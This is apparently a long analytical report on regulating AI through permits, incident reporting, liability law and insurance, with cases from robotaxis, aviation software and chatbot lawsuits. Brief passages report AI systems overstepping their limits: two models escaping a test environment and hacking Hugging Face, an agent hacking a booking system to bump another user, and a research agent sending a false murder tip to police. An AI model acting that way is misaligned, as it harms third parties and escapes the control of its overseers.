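The state's permission may not be enough. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so it is unclear whether Nolla's product is a device that needs FDA review. Doctronic's executives consider their AI part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and would not tell Perrone whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

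### Permission to drive without a driver

The US government lets manufacturers certify their own driverless cars, as it does with other cars, and no federal agency has to approve the driving software before it goes on the road. Several states require some form of approval. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and offering cars to the public. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may charge passengers.

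In the European Union, a government authority must approve each type of vehicle before it can be sold. For a fully automated car, the authority examines the manufacturer's safety evidence, checks how the company manages safety and has the vehicle tested. EU rules from 2022 initially limited these approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year.

Type approval requires more evidence at the start than a California permit, for which the state relies heavily on the developer's own tests and declarations. But once a company is operating, an official can withdraw its permit, which is faster than seeking a recall.

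### How Cruise lost its permits

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let two companies, Waymo and Cruise, charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city's fire and transport officials had objected. General Motors (GM) owned most of Cruise.

On October 2 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then pulled toward the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. The software had not correctly identified the type of collision.

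The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise's staff had shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, and a law firm it hired concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video but may have had connection problems. The firm also concluded that staff did not mention the dragging aloud.

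Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days and recalled 950 cars to change their software. The chief executive resigned, and the company laid off about a quarter of its staff. During 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the Public Utilities Commission, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency (NHTSA), and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion. It cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

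The three payments add up to about $2.1 million, which a company of Cruise's size could treat as a minor expense, but losing the permits stopped its business. In the earlier inequality, most of *L* came from the power to withdraw permission and very little from fines. The case also gave other operators a strong reason to be open with regulators, since the dispute over the video hurt Cruise at least as much as the crash did.

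But the permit system did not prevent the injury. California had let Cruise expand before anyone outside the company had determined what its cars would do if a person were trapped underneath. A permit makes a developer care about harms that officials test for or later discover, and officials discovered this one only after the injury.

### Do permits change what companies disclose?

Companies with driverless permits in California must report collisions to the state. Those still testing have also had to report how often a human or the system ended automated driving. Tesla has sold a feature called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without making these reports. It told the DMV that California's permit rules did not apply because the feature was driver assistance, with a human who must watch the road and remain responsible.

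Federal crash reporting covers both kinds of system, but Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential, while Waymo publishes data that outsiders can download and compare with official reports.

Waymo reported that its cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, with 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. A somewhat unfair comparison could not easily explain all of such a large gap. The mileage is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because Americans die on the roads at a rate of only a little over one per 100 million miles.

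A good average can also hide a particular fault. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. When systems with the same design fail in the same way, engineers call it a common mode failure, and McDermid and colleagues discuss this danger for AI. A mistake in shared software can recur across a whole fleet, so it can endanger more children than one careless human driver would.

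Permits are probably only part of the reason for Waymo's openness. A company whose cars have no human driver has nobody else to blame for a crash, and it has to persuade passengers to get in. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, completed a safety case before it began driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025, when the state required no such permit. It was also easier for Tesla to disclose less because its customers were legally the drivers.

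None of these companies publishes its safety spending in a form that allows comparison. The disclosure record suggests that permits lead companies to disclose more information, but it doesn't show whether permits make them spend more on safety than they already do because their vehicles have no driver.

### Why learned software strains aircraft rules

Aviation has been slower to approve AI. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, relies on detailed requirements. These are easy to write for a rule such as "open the valve if the tank is low," but hard to write for a neural network that finds runways in camera images. Engineers can require the network to find the runway, but they can't write down which combinations of pixels count as a runway. The network learns that from training images.

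The Level A tests of a program's decisions are also much less informative for a neural network, because the code that runs it mostly repeats multiplications and additions and contains few decisions. A handful of images might run all of that code without including fog, snow or a low sun, the conditions most likely to cause trouble.

European regulators want to supplement these checks with what they call learning assurance. The developer defines the conditions in which the system will operate, shows that the training data represent them, and tests the trained model on separate data. EASA published guidance on this in 2024 for AI that assists pilots or works alongside them. In November 2025 it opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, and the work continued into 2026.

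Committees of SAE International and EUROCAE began writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation in 2019 and had not published it by the end of 2025. The standard is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Its first version focuses on models that engineers train in advance and then freeze. The FAA's 2024 roadmap also separates frozen models from those that keep learning in service. Models that keep learning would be much harder to certify because the aircraft in use would no longer contain the software that the authority examined.

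Even a frozen model can't easily meet aviation's one-in-a-billion target for catastrophic failures. The manufacturer of a runway detector can instead add ordinary software that checks the detector's answers against satellite navigation and rejects implausible ones, or limit the detector to functions where a failure would be minor.

Aviation regulators don't approve a product if they are uncertain about the evidence that it is safe. A developer can't get a neural network into an airliner's flight controls by calling it general-purpose. But software on a pilot's tablet faces lighter rules, so AI may well reach the cockpit there first.

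### Reports after release

No approval process can anticipate every hazard, so health and transport regulators also collect reports of harm after release. In the United States, Congress introduced both approval and reporting requirements for drugs in response to disasters. In 1937, more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had sold without safety testing. The following year, Congress required evidence of safety before sale, and in 1962 it required drug companies to report adverse reactions.

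In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compared 11 reporting systems as models for AI. Four of these systems show how much the rules vary.

| System | Who must report | Protection for people who report | Can the public see reports? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA's drug reporting system | Manufacturers; doctors and patients may | Shield from civil liability for health providers who report voluntarily | Yes |
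| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Nobody | Shield from civil liability and from some FAA penalties | Only in anonymized form |
| NHTSA's early warning system | Vehicle manufacturers | Reports may be anonymous | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | Nobody | None formally | Yes |

A company that reports a fault gives regulators and injured people evidence to use against it, so it may prefer to stay silent. Governments can punish companies for hiding faults, as prosecutors did when Cruise filed a false report, or they can protect those who report them. Pilots, for example, report their mistakes to NASA, which runs the aviation reporting system with the FAA, and in return the FAA is not allowed to suspend their licenses for what they report.

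Protection weakens the penalty for the original mistake, so it makes most sense for near misses, where nobody needs compensation and the information is valuable. For AI, Gailmard and colleagues recommend requiring reports only for a narrow set of severe events and keeping the rest voluntary. If the rules covered too much, trivial reports could make the serious ones harder to find.

NHTSA has already gone further than most regulators with automated driving. Gailmard and colleagues describe its requirement that developers report crashes within a day. In 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline to five days for many cases. The reports help the agency spot faults that occur in several cities and demand recalls.

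A wrong medical answer may be harder to recognize than a crash, because a patient who gets worse after following it may blame the illness. A doctor who accepts a bad recommendation may report it as their own error of judgment, or not report it at all. This is a reason to review a sample of an AI's decisions, as in Utah, even when nobody has complained.

### Delay, avoidance and relabeling

Requiring approval can harm people by keeping a good product from them. Nolla's chief executive told ASCO AI in Oncology that the company's AI would help people who otherwise face long waits or go without care. If Waymo's figures are even roughly right, some people suffer avoidable serious injuries every year that a city delays Waymo's cars. The Chamber of Commerce warns that a badly designed FDA framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber represents companies that would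 pay for the approvals, but such delays do harm patients.

A demanding approval process can also push developers toward products that don't need approval. Suppose a medical chatbot would earn $50 million if approved, but getting it through the FDA would cost $20 million, leaving $30 million. The developer could instead sell a general chatbot with a medical disclaimer, earn $40 million and expect to lose $2 million in lawsuits. That leaves $38 million, so the developer avoids approval. Requiring another $10 million of evidence would make the approved product safer on paper, but it would also cut the profit to $20 million and make the developer even less likely to build it.

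In December 2016 Uber began offering rides in self-driving cars in San Francisco without a testing permit. It argued that the cars were not autonomous under California law because a person had to monitor them. The state's DMV disagreed and revoked the cars' registrations. Uber moved them to Arizona, which required no comparable permit, and in 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian there.

Medical AI companies may have similar choices. Perrone found that Texas and Wyoming were also waiving rules for AI, and that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and elsewhere had introduced bills to license AI medical services. Daniel Aaron, a law professor at the University of Utah, expects companies that expand before the evidence supports it to benefit in the short term but risk a public backlash.

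Regulators can reduce avoidance of approval rules by making approval easier to get for narrow, low-risk uses, as Utah has done for acne. They can also define a regulated product by what it does instead of what its maker calls it. California's rule stopped Uber's experiment in about a week because the DMV looked at what the cars could do. But the DMV also accepted for years that Tesla's system was driver assistance, so this approach depends on which systems officials decide to cover and how readily they enforce that decision.

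## Can lawsuits and insurers force developers to invest in safety?

Most general-purpose models can be released without anyone's approval, so their developers usually face legal action only after an accident. An injured person or a state can sue, and an insurer may have to pay the damages. The prospect of paying damages can make a developer take precautions, but only against harms that a court would probably hold it liable for and that it could afford to pay for.

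### What an accident costs and what the developer pays

Steven Shavell, co-author of the survey behind the earlier inequality, developed much of the standard economic theory of accident law in the 1980s. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, which leaves a chance *p*(*x*) of an accident that does harm *H*. Society wants the company to choose the *x* that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

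*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*.

The company minimizes its own costs instead:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *q* × min(*H*, *W*).

Here *q* is the chance that a court makes the company pay, and *W* is the value of the company's assets. The payment is capped at min(*H*, *W*), the smaller of the harm and the assets, because nobody can collect more than the company has. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" if its assets are worth less than the harm it could do.

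Suppose a $20 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $10 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It saves society an expected $100 million, five times its cost. A developer with $1 billion in assets and a 50% chance of having to pay saves only an expected 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $5 million, so it doesn't buy the safeguard. The table varies the developer's assets and its chance of having to pay.

| Chance of having to pay | Developer's assets | Developer's expected saving | Buys the safeguard? |
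|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | $5 million | No |
| 100% | $1 billion | $10 million | No |
| 50% | $10 billion | $50 million | Yes |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 million | No |

Even if courts always made the small developer pay, this safeguard would not be worthwhile for it. A rich developer also skips the safeguard if it expects to avoid paying nine times in ten.

According to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might have had to raise the money from nervous investors. Trout put Anthropic in a similar position, but the company has since held an initial public offering worth about $81 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

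Trout concludes that limited assets are not the main problem at the large developers, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. Trout thinks competition for the market and overconfidence matter more. That may be right for a $20 billion accident, but Trout chose that figure because insurers could cover it, and a disaster could cost far more. If an AI-assisted attack cut off power or payments across a large country, the damage could exceed the total assets of almost any developer.

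Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance and certification for AI agents. The company did not fund the article.

### Negligence and strict liability

Most American injury cases depend on negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. Some activities remain dangerous however careful people are. Tech Policy Press gives the example of blasting with dynamite, which can throw debris somewhere unexpected. For these activities, courts apply strict liability, which makes the company pay for harm even if it took reasonable care. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule in many places for someone who keeps a tiger.

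Strict liability can give a developer with limited assets a weaker incentive to invest in safety than negligence does. The formula above describes strict liability, under which the developer in the example is still liable for the remaining 1% risk after buying the safeguard. Under negligence, buying the safeguard frees it from liability altogether, provided the court accepts that this was reasonable care. The safeguard therefore saves it 0.02 × 0.5 × $1 billion, or $10 million, instead of $5 million. With $3 billion in assets, the developer would save $30 million under negligence and buy the safeguard. Under strict liability it would save $15 million and decline, unless switching to strict liability also raised the chance of having to pay.

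Advocates of strict liability expect it to force developers to invest in safety. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, argues in a summary of its model bill that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety choices. To show that omitting a safeguard was unreasonable, a victim would need to know that it existed, what it would have cost and how much risk it would have removed. If proving fault is that hard, *q* under negligence may be nearer 10% than 50%, and strict liability then gives the stronger incentive.

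Strict liability also affects decisions that courts rarely examine. When courts judge whether a developer took reasonable care, they tend to look at what other companies do, so a developer gains little by inventing a safeguard that nobody else uses. A developer that must pay for every accident saves money when a new safeguard prevents one, and it also has a reason to release a risky model to fewer people.

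### Proving the cause and dividing the blame

A victim must also show that the model caused the harm. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his death and that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had bypassed its safeguards, and that it had not caused his death. A jury would have to decide what he would have done without ChatGPT, a question that did not arise for the passengers killed in the 737 MAX crashes.

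Blame is easier to place when a model acts on its own. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days. Hugging Face had technical staff and detailed records, and OpenAI was running the models itself. Seven months earlier, Trout had used almost the same event, a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, as a hypothetical example of a catastrophic accident that harms third parties.

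In most deployments, several companies and a user share control. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. A court might blame the model's developer, the cloud provider, the company that built the agent, or the user.

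Splitting damages between the developer and the deployer can leave neither with enough reason to prevent an accident. Suppose an accident will cause $10 million in damage unless one of them spends $7 million to prevent it. If a court would split the damages equally, each expects to pay $5 million, so neither spends the $7 million. Making one of them pay the full amount solves this, but it should be the one that can prevent the harm most cheaply. Trout finds that scholars increasingly think this is the developer, with many exceptions.

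Contracts may undo the court's division of liability. The Future of Life Institute complains that developers use them to pass liability to smaller companies that have little ability to test or fix the model. In principle, those companies could demand a lower price in return, so that the developer would still bear the cost, but they would first need to know how large the risk was.

### Did product changes follow the lawsuits?

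The best-known cases concern Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. More families sued it over the following year, and OpenAI soon faced similar suits. Both companies changed their products shortly afterwards.

| Lawsuit | Product change | Time between them | Other pressure |
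|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia against Character.AI, October 2024 | Prompts directing users to a suicide hotline, more protection for minors | About a day | News coverage of the death |
| Texas families against Character.AI, December 2024 | Separate model for teenagers, parental controls promised | Three days | Texas attorney general's investigation |
| Raine family against OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls | One week to the announcement, five to the launch | Warning letter from 44 attorneys general |
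| Three more families against Character.AI, September 2025 | End of open-ended chat for under-18s announced | Six weeks | Federal inquiry, new California law, bill in the US Senate |

The shortest gaps between a lawsuit and a safety change are the weakest evidence that the lawsuit caused the work. No company designs and tests a new safeguard in a day, so Character.AI must have prepared its first changes before Garcia sued, perhaps because it knew of the death. The suit may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

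The ban on open-ended chat for minors was a much larger concession, since it removed the main product from a group that used it heavily. In *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, Giella quotes the company calling its steps "more conservative than our peers." By then the company faced several suits and had failed to get the first one dismissed, but regulators and legislators were also putting pressure on it. The lawsuits probably contributed to the ban, both directly and by giving politicians named victims to talk about, but nobody can say how much.

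In May 2025 the judge in Garcia's case allowed product liability claims to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* explains that the court treated Character.AI's model as a product rather than a service, which allows claims of strict liability for defects. Treating the model as a product may also weaken developers' defenses under Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what their users post.

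The families sued both Character.AI and Google, where Character.AI's founders had worked on chatbots and to which they had since returned. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any jury had decided whether the product was defective, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the court filings. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* lists five settled cases from four states, all on confidential terms. Other developers therefore learned that such suits can survive a motion to dismiss, but not how much losing one would cost.

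OpenAI faced seven more lawsuits in November 2025, four of them over suicides. In December 2025 the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman killed by her son, sued, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. She was a third party with no say in his use of the product. The suit over the death of a woman with epilepsy, described earlier, followed in October 2026.

State attorneys general have also sued OpenAI, Florida's in June 2026 and eight others on October 14, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." An attorney general can ask a court to order changes to a product and has less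 reason than a grieving family to accept a confidential settlement, so these suits may lead to more specific safety duties than private suits have.

Almost all of these cases were brought by chatbot users who were badly hurt, or by their relatives. Such injuries are a small part of the harm AI could do. Lawyers have little reason, for example, to take a case where a thousand people each lost $50.

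### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its blog post *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," and CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* covers it alongside the families' lawsuits. The lawsuits may have contributed to the bankruptcy, but the company did not give legal trouble as the only cause.

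Character.AI's accounts suggest that operating costs, rather than lawsuits, were the main cause of its bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays figures from the chief executive's court declaration, as reported by the news site 404 Media. Between January and August 2026, the company spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on staff, or about $9.5 million a month. Its revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. At that rate of spending, it would have lost more than $4 million even in its best month, before legal costs. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company described the business as unsustainable even without its enormous legal costs.

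The case is better evidence about *W*. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), a buyer offered just over $32 million for the platform in December 2026, and Disney offered $20 million for a license and some other assets. If the court approves both sales, they will raise about $52 million, and lenders and suppliers may also have claims on that money. A company like this has almost no more financial reason to prevent a $500 million accident than a $52 million one.

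Bankruptcy also gave public officials a chance to intervene that the lawsuits hadn't, because a judge had to approve the sale of the company's assets. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale of users' private chats. Under the terms announced in December, the buyer will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18. The announcement doesn't attribute this to the states, but they had asked for that kind of data to be protected.

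### Washington's turn to liability

In the fall of 2026, senior figures in the Trump administration began presenting liability as an alternative to new AI rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thought existing liability law would work better. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand, and the administration demanded that developers disclose incidents.

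Existing law may be too weak to force developers to invest in safety. Legal experts told Eastland that few precedents establish who pays for damage caused by a rogue agent or how careful a developer must be. When that duty of care is vague, a cautious company can overspend on safety, while a risk-taking company bets that no court will enforce the duty.

Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation, since aviation has both. He made the same case to the Senate in 2023, warning that a lawsuit could take a decade. Senator Josh Hawley answered that the threat alone was powerful, asking, "how would IBM like to be sued for a hundred billion dollars?" A large enough suit frightens any company, but delay weakens the threat. A developer that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats a $1 billion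 judgment due in ten years as a cost of about $390 million today, and the managers who skipped a safeguard may have left before the judgment arrives.

Strict liability has attracted support partly because plaintiffs would not have to prove fault, which is among the hardest things to establish. Kahn links the growing support to a series of incidents, including an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in visa applications and sent a false murder tip to the police. He also writes that strict liability might not work, could curtail open-source AI, and might push developers into their customers' businesses.

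A company that publishes an open model for anyone to download can't watch how people use it or switch it off, so it would probably stop publishing if it had to pay for everything users did with it. Many downloadable models pose little danger, and a rule limited to catastrophes caused by the most powerful systems, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would spare most of them. For dangerous models, supporters of liability might argue that a developer shouldn't release what it can't control.

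A developer that must pay for a customer's mistakes has a reason to do the customer's work itself and control how the model behaves. That could make some products safer, but it would also leave fewer independent companies.

Strict liability may also discourage useful products. A model can help many people who pay its developer little or nothing. Ramakrishnan considers this in a law-review article when discussing liability for misuse. A developer that pays for all of a model's harm but collects only part of its benefit may withhold a model that would do more good than harm.

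Some legislators have considered limiting developers' liability instead. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for events such as 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI's representative argued for a federal framework instead of a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," according to Quartz (2026). *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic backed a competing bill.

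Offering developers legal protection in exchange for openness can make sense. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that could encourage companies to accept audits and disclose problems, much as pilots who report mistakes receive some protection. But the Illinois bill would protect developers from liability for the largest harms, which they have too little reason to guard against even without that protection. Publishing a report costs far less than a $20 million safeguard. A developer that was careless but not reckless could publish the report, skip the safeguard and owe nothing.

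### The European directive

The European Union has chosen a form of strict liability. Its revised Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, whether a customer installs it or uses it online. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect.

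The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume the defect or its link to the harm, provided the claimant shows that the one being presumed is likely. Both measures raise *q* in the formula. A developer also remains responsible for defects introduced by updates under its control, and it can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person.

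The directive leaves large gaps. Only people can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it after a break-in. It covers death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial loss. A developer can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense could be important for AI, because developers often can't explain their systems' behavior.

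It is also unclear how courts will treat bad advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered the case of a reader who was hurt after following an Austrian newspaper column, which said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court decided that inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product, because the law covered goods and not the information in them. If a chatbot gives someone a dangerous schedule for reducing epilepsy medicine, its developer may compare it to the newspaper. The injured person would answer that the software generated the advice and that the directive covers software. The injured person's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet had to choose between the two under the new rules.

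The Commission had proposed a separate directive to help people bring fault-based lawsuits over AI, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Did liability make older products safer?

The evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout's review of the research finds that more liability sometimes has little or no effect on product safety, and that it sometimes increases innovation and sometimes reduces it. Viscusi and Moore (1993) found that moderate liability costs encouraged American manufacturers to develop new products, while very high costs discouraged them.

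High liability costs can help drive manufacturers out of a market, as happened with small aircraft. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 of them in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed liability costs, although fuel prices, recessions and a large stock of used planes also hurt sales. In 1994 Congress protected manufacturers from most suits over planes more than 18 years old, and Cessna returned to the market.

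Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, used that age limit to test how liability affects safety. Accidents became less likely once a plane passed 18 and its maker could no longer be sued, probably because owners and pilots took more care when they couldn't count on compensation from the manufacturer. The planes' designs were already fixed, so the result doesn't show that liability had failed to improve them. It does suggest that making the developer pay for everything can make users less careful, at least where they have much control over the danger, and a pilot has far more control than a child talking to a chatbot.

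Courts that punish the makers of safe products drive out careful companies along with careless ones, as happened with vaccines in the 1980s. Parents sued the makers of the whooping-cough vaccine over brain damage that later research did not link to it. Vaccine prices rose sharply, and most American makers left the market. Congress responded in 1986 with a no-fault compensation fund, financed by a tax on vaccines. Cause is similarly difficult to establish in lawsuits that blame chatbots for suicides.

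The oil industry offers clearer evidence about the effect of limited assets. Trout cites Boomhower (2019), who studied a Texas rule requiring oil and gas producers to have financial backing, such as an insurer's bond, for environmental damage. Pollution fell after the rule took effect, and some of the smallest producers closed or sold their wells. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) had found that the number of small firms in hazardous industries rose as liability grew, apparently because a small firm has less to lose. A large AI developer could likewise limit its liability by leaving a risky product to a partner with few assets, unless courts held the developer liable anyway.

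### How an insurer can demand safeguards

Insurance can make companies less careful, because a company that no longer pays for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by charging careful customers less, making customers pay part of each loss, inspecting their businesses, or refusing coverage until they install a safeguard.

If the developer with $1 billion in assets buys $1 billion of cover, its insurer expects to pay $10 million in claims without the safeguard and $5 million with it. An insurer that sets premiums equal to expected claims would cut the premium by $5 million. The developer would have saved the same amount uninsured, so it still declines the safeguard. If the law instead requires $10 billion of cover, the safeguard cuts expected claims from $100 million to $50 million, and the premium falls by $50 million, which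 is enough to cover the safeguard's cost. The developer would never buy that much cover voluntarily, because most of it would protect victims whom it couldn't otherwise pay. The calculation also assumes that the insurer can see the safeguard and knows how much it reduces expected claims.

Steam boilers are the classic example of insurers improving safety. Boilers exploded often in the 19th century, and in 1866 a group in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured and could refuse cover for dangerous ones, and the company spent a large part of its premiums on inspections. Boilers became much safer over the following decades, but better steel and new laws helped too. After an explosion killed 58 people at a Massachusetts shoe factory in 1905, the state made rules for boilers, and engineers published a national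 code a few years later.

Boilers were unusually well suited to insurance. An explosion usually destroyed the owner's own factory, so owners wanted both coverage and the insurer's advice. Boilers were similar to one another, they failed often enough for inspectors to learn what to look for, and one explosion didn't set off others. By contrast, an AI model can change every few months, serious accidents are still rare, and one fault can affect thousands of customers on the same day.

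Nuclear power looks more like AI in these respects. Private insurers would not fully cover a reactor disaster, so in 1957 Congress limited operators' liability and required them to buy what insurance was available. Operators now carry $500 million of private insurance per site. If an accident costs more, all the country's reactor operators contribute, so each can lose money through another's carelessness. Their contributions bring the total to about $16 billion.

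After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and a mutual insurer they own considers the institute's ratings. The plants have since become more reliable. But a federal regulator also licenses them and can shut them down, so we can't tell from nuclear power what insurers would achieve alone.

Insurers can also fund safety research that no single customer would pay for. American car insurers support an institute that rates how well cars protect people and avoid crashes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that the institute's ratings stay reliable because insurers lose money if they misjudge the risk, while an auditor chosen by a developer has no such stake.

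Insurers sometimes reduce their losses without making anyone safer. Critics cited by Trout say some insurers underprice risks to win customers and encourage box-checking or hiding information. After a cyberattack, for example, an insurer may send in lawyers who discourage written reports because a future plaintiff could use them. That can reduce the payout but make the next attack harder to prevent.

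### Exclusions and new AI policies

Many companies had some cover for AI without asking for it, because their general policies didn't mention AI. Trout reports that brokers expected these policies to cover most AI losses seen by late 2025, such as those from invented answers or copyright claims. Cover for catastrophes was more limited, because policies commonly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any single error. If one mistake leads to 50 lawsuits and the limit per claim is $5 million, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

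Insurers then began to remove the accidental cover. In late 2025, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked US regulators to let them exclude AI liabilities from some policies, though AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. In September 2026, *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposed four policy changes to rebuild the market.

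Insurers are retreating partly because many losses could occur together. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not an AI failure that caused 10,000 losses at once. The newspaper reported in 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, although one of its sources disputed the figure. Even $300 million would cover only 3% of the losses from the $10 billion accident in the example.

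Excluding chatbot mistakes from insurance coverage may improve safety for a while, because a deployer that must pay for those mistakes itself has more reason to test its chatbot or choose a better one. But the insurer that would have inspected the chatbot is no longer involved, and a small deployer may accept the risk of bankruptcy rather than make its chatbot safer.

*Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes how specialist insurers and start-ups are entering the gap. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It might pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. AIUC, Trout's employer, has written AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents that combines company controls with outside testing and links certification to insurance. A low test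 score can mean a higher premium or no policy, which gives the deployer a reason to fix the agent.

These products suit errors that happen often enough to measure. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists many things that insurers of AI agents still need, including incident data, catastrophe models and ways to monitor customers. It treats extreme risks, such as biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, as a separate problem that may need government backing or an insurer owned by the developers.

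### An insurer owned by its rivals

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Trout, Kvist and Dattani (2026) propose a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, for the developers of the most advanced models. The developers would put their own money at risk, enforce shared standards, review one another's incidents and pay jointly for safety research. Trout, Kvist and Dattani think courts are too slow and poorly equipped to do this, and that most lawsuits end in settlements drafted by lawyers rather than in investigations by experts.

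Trout, Dattani and Kvist all have a commercial interest in AI insurance, because Kvist and Dattani founded AIUC, where Trout works. In an earlier article, *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they pointed to the fire-insurance mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick and helped spread fire prevention.

Members of a mutual would police one another because each gains from the others' safeguards. Suppose the example's $10 billion of cover is shared by five developers of equal size that pay equal premiums. If one member buys the $20 million safeguard, the mutual's expected claims fall by $50 million. The buyer gets only a fifth of that, $10 million, so it would rather not buy it, but the other four would gain $40 million between them. They have a strong reason to make the safeguard a condition of membership, and they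 understand the technology well enough to notice if it is missing.

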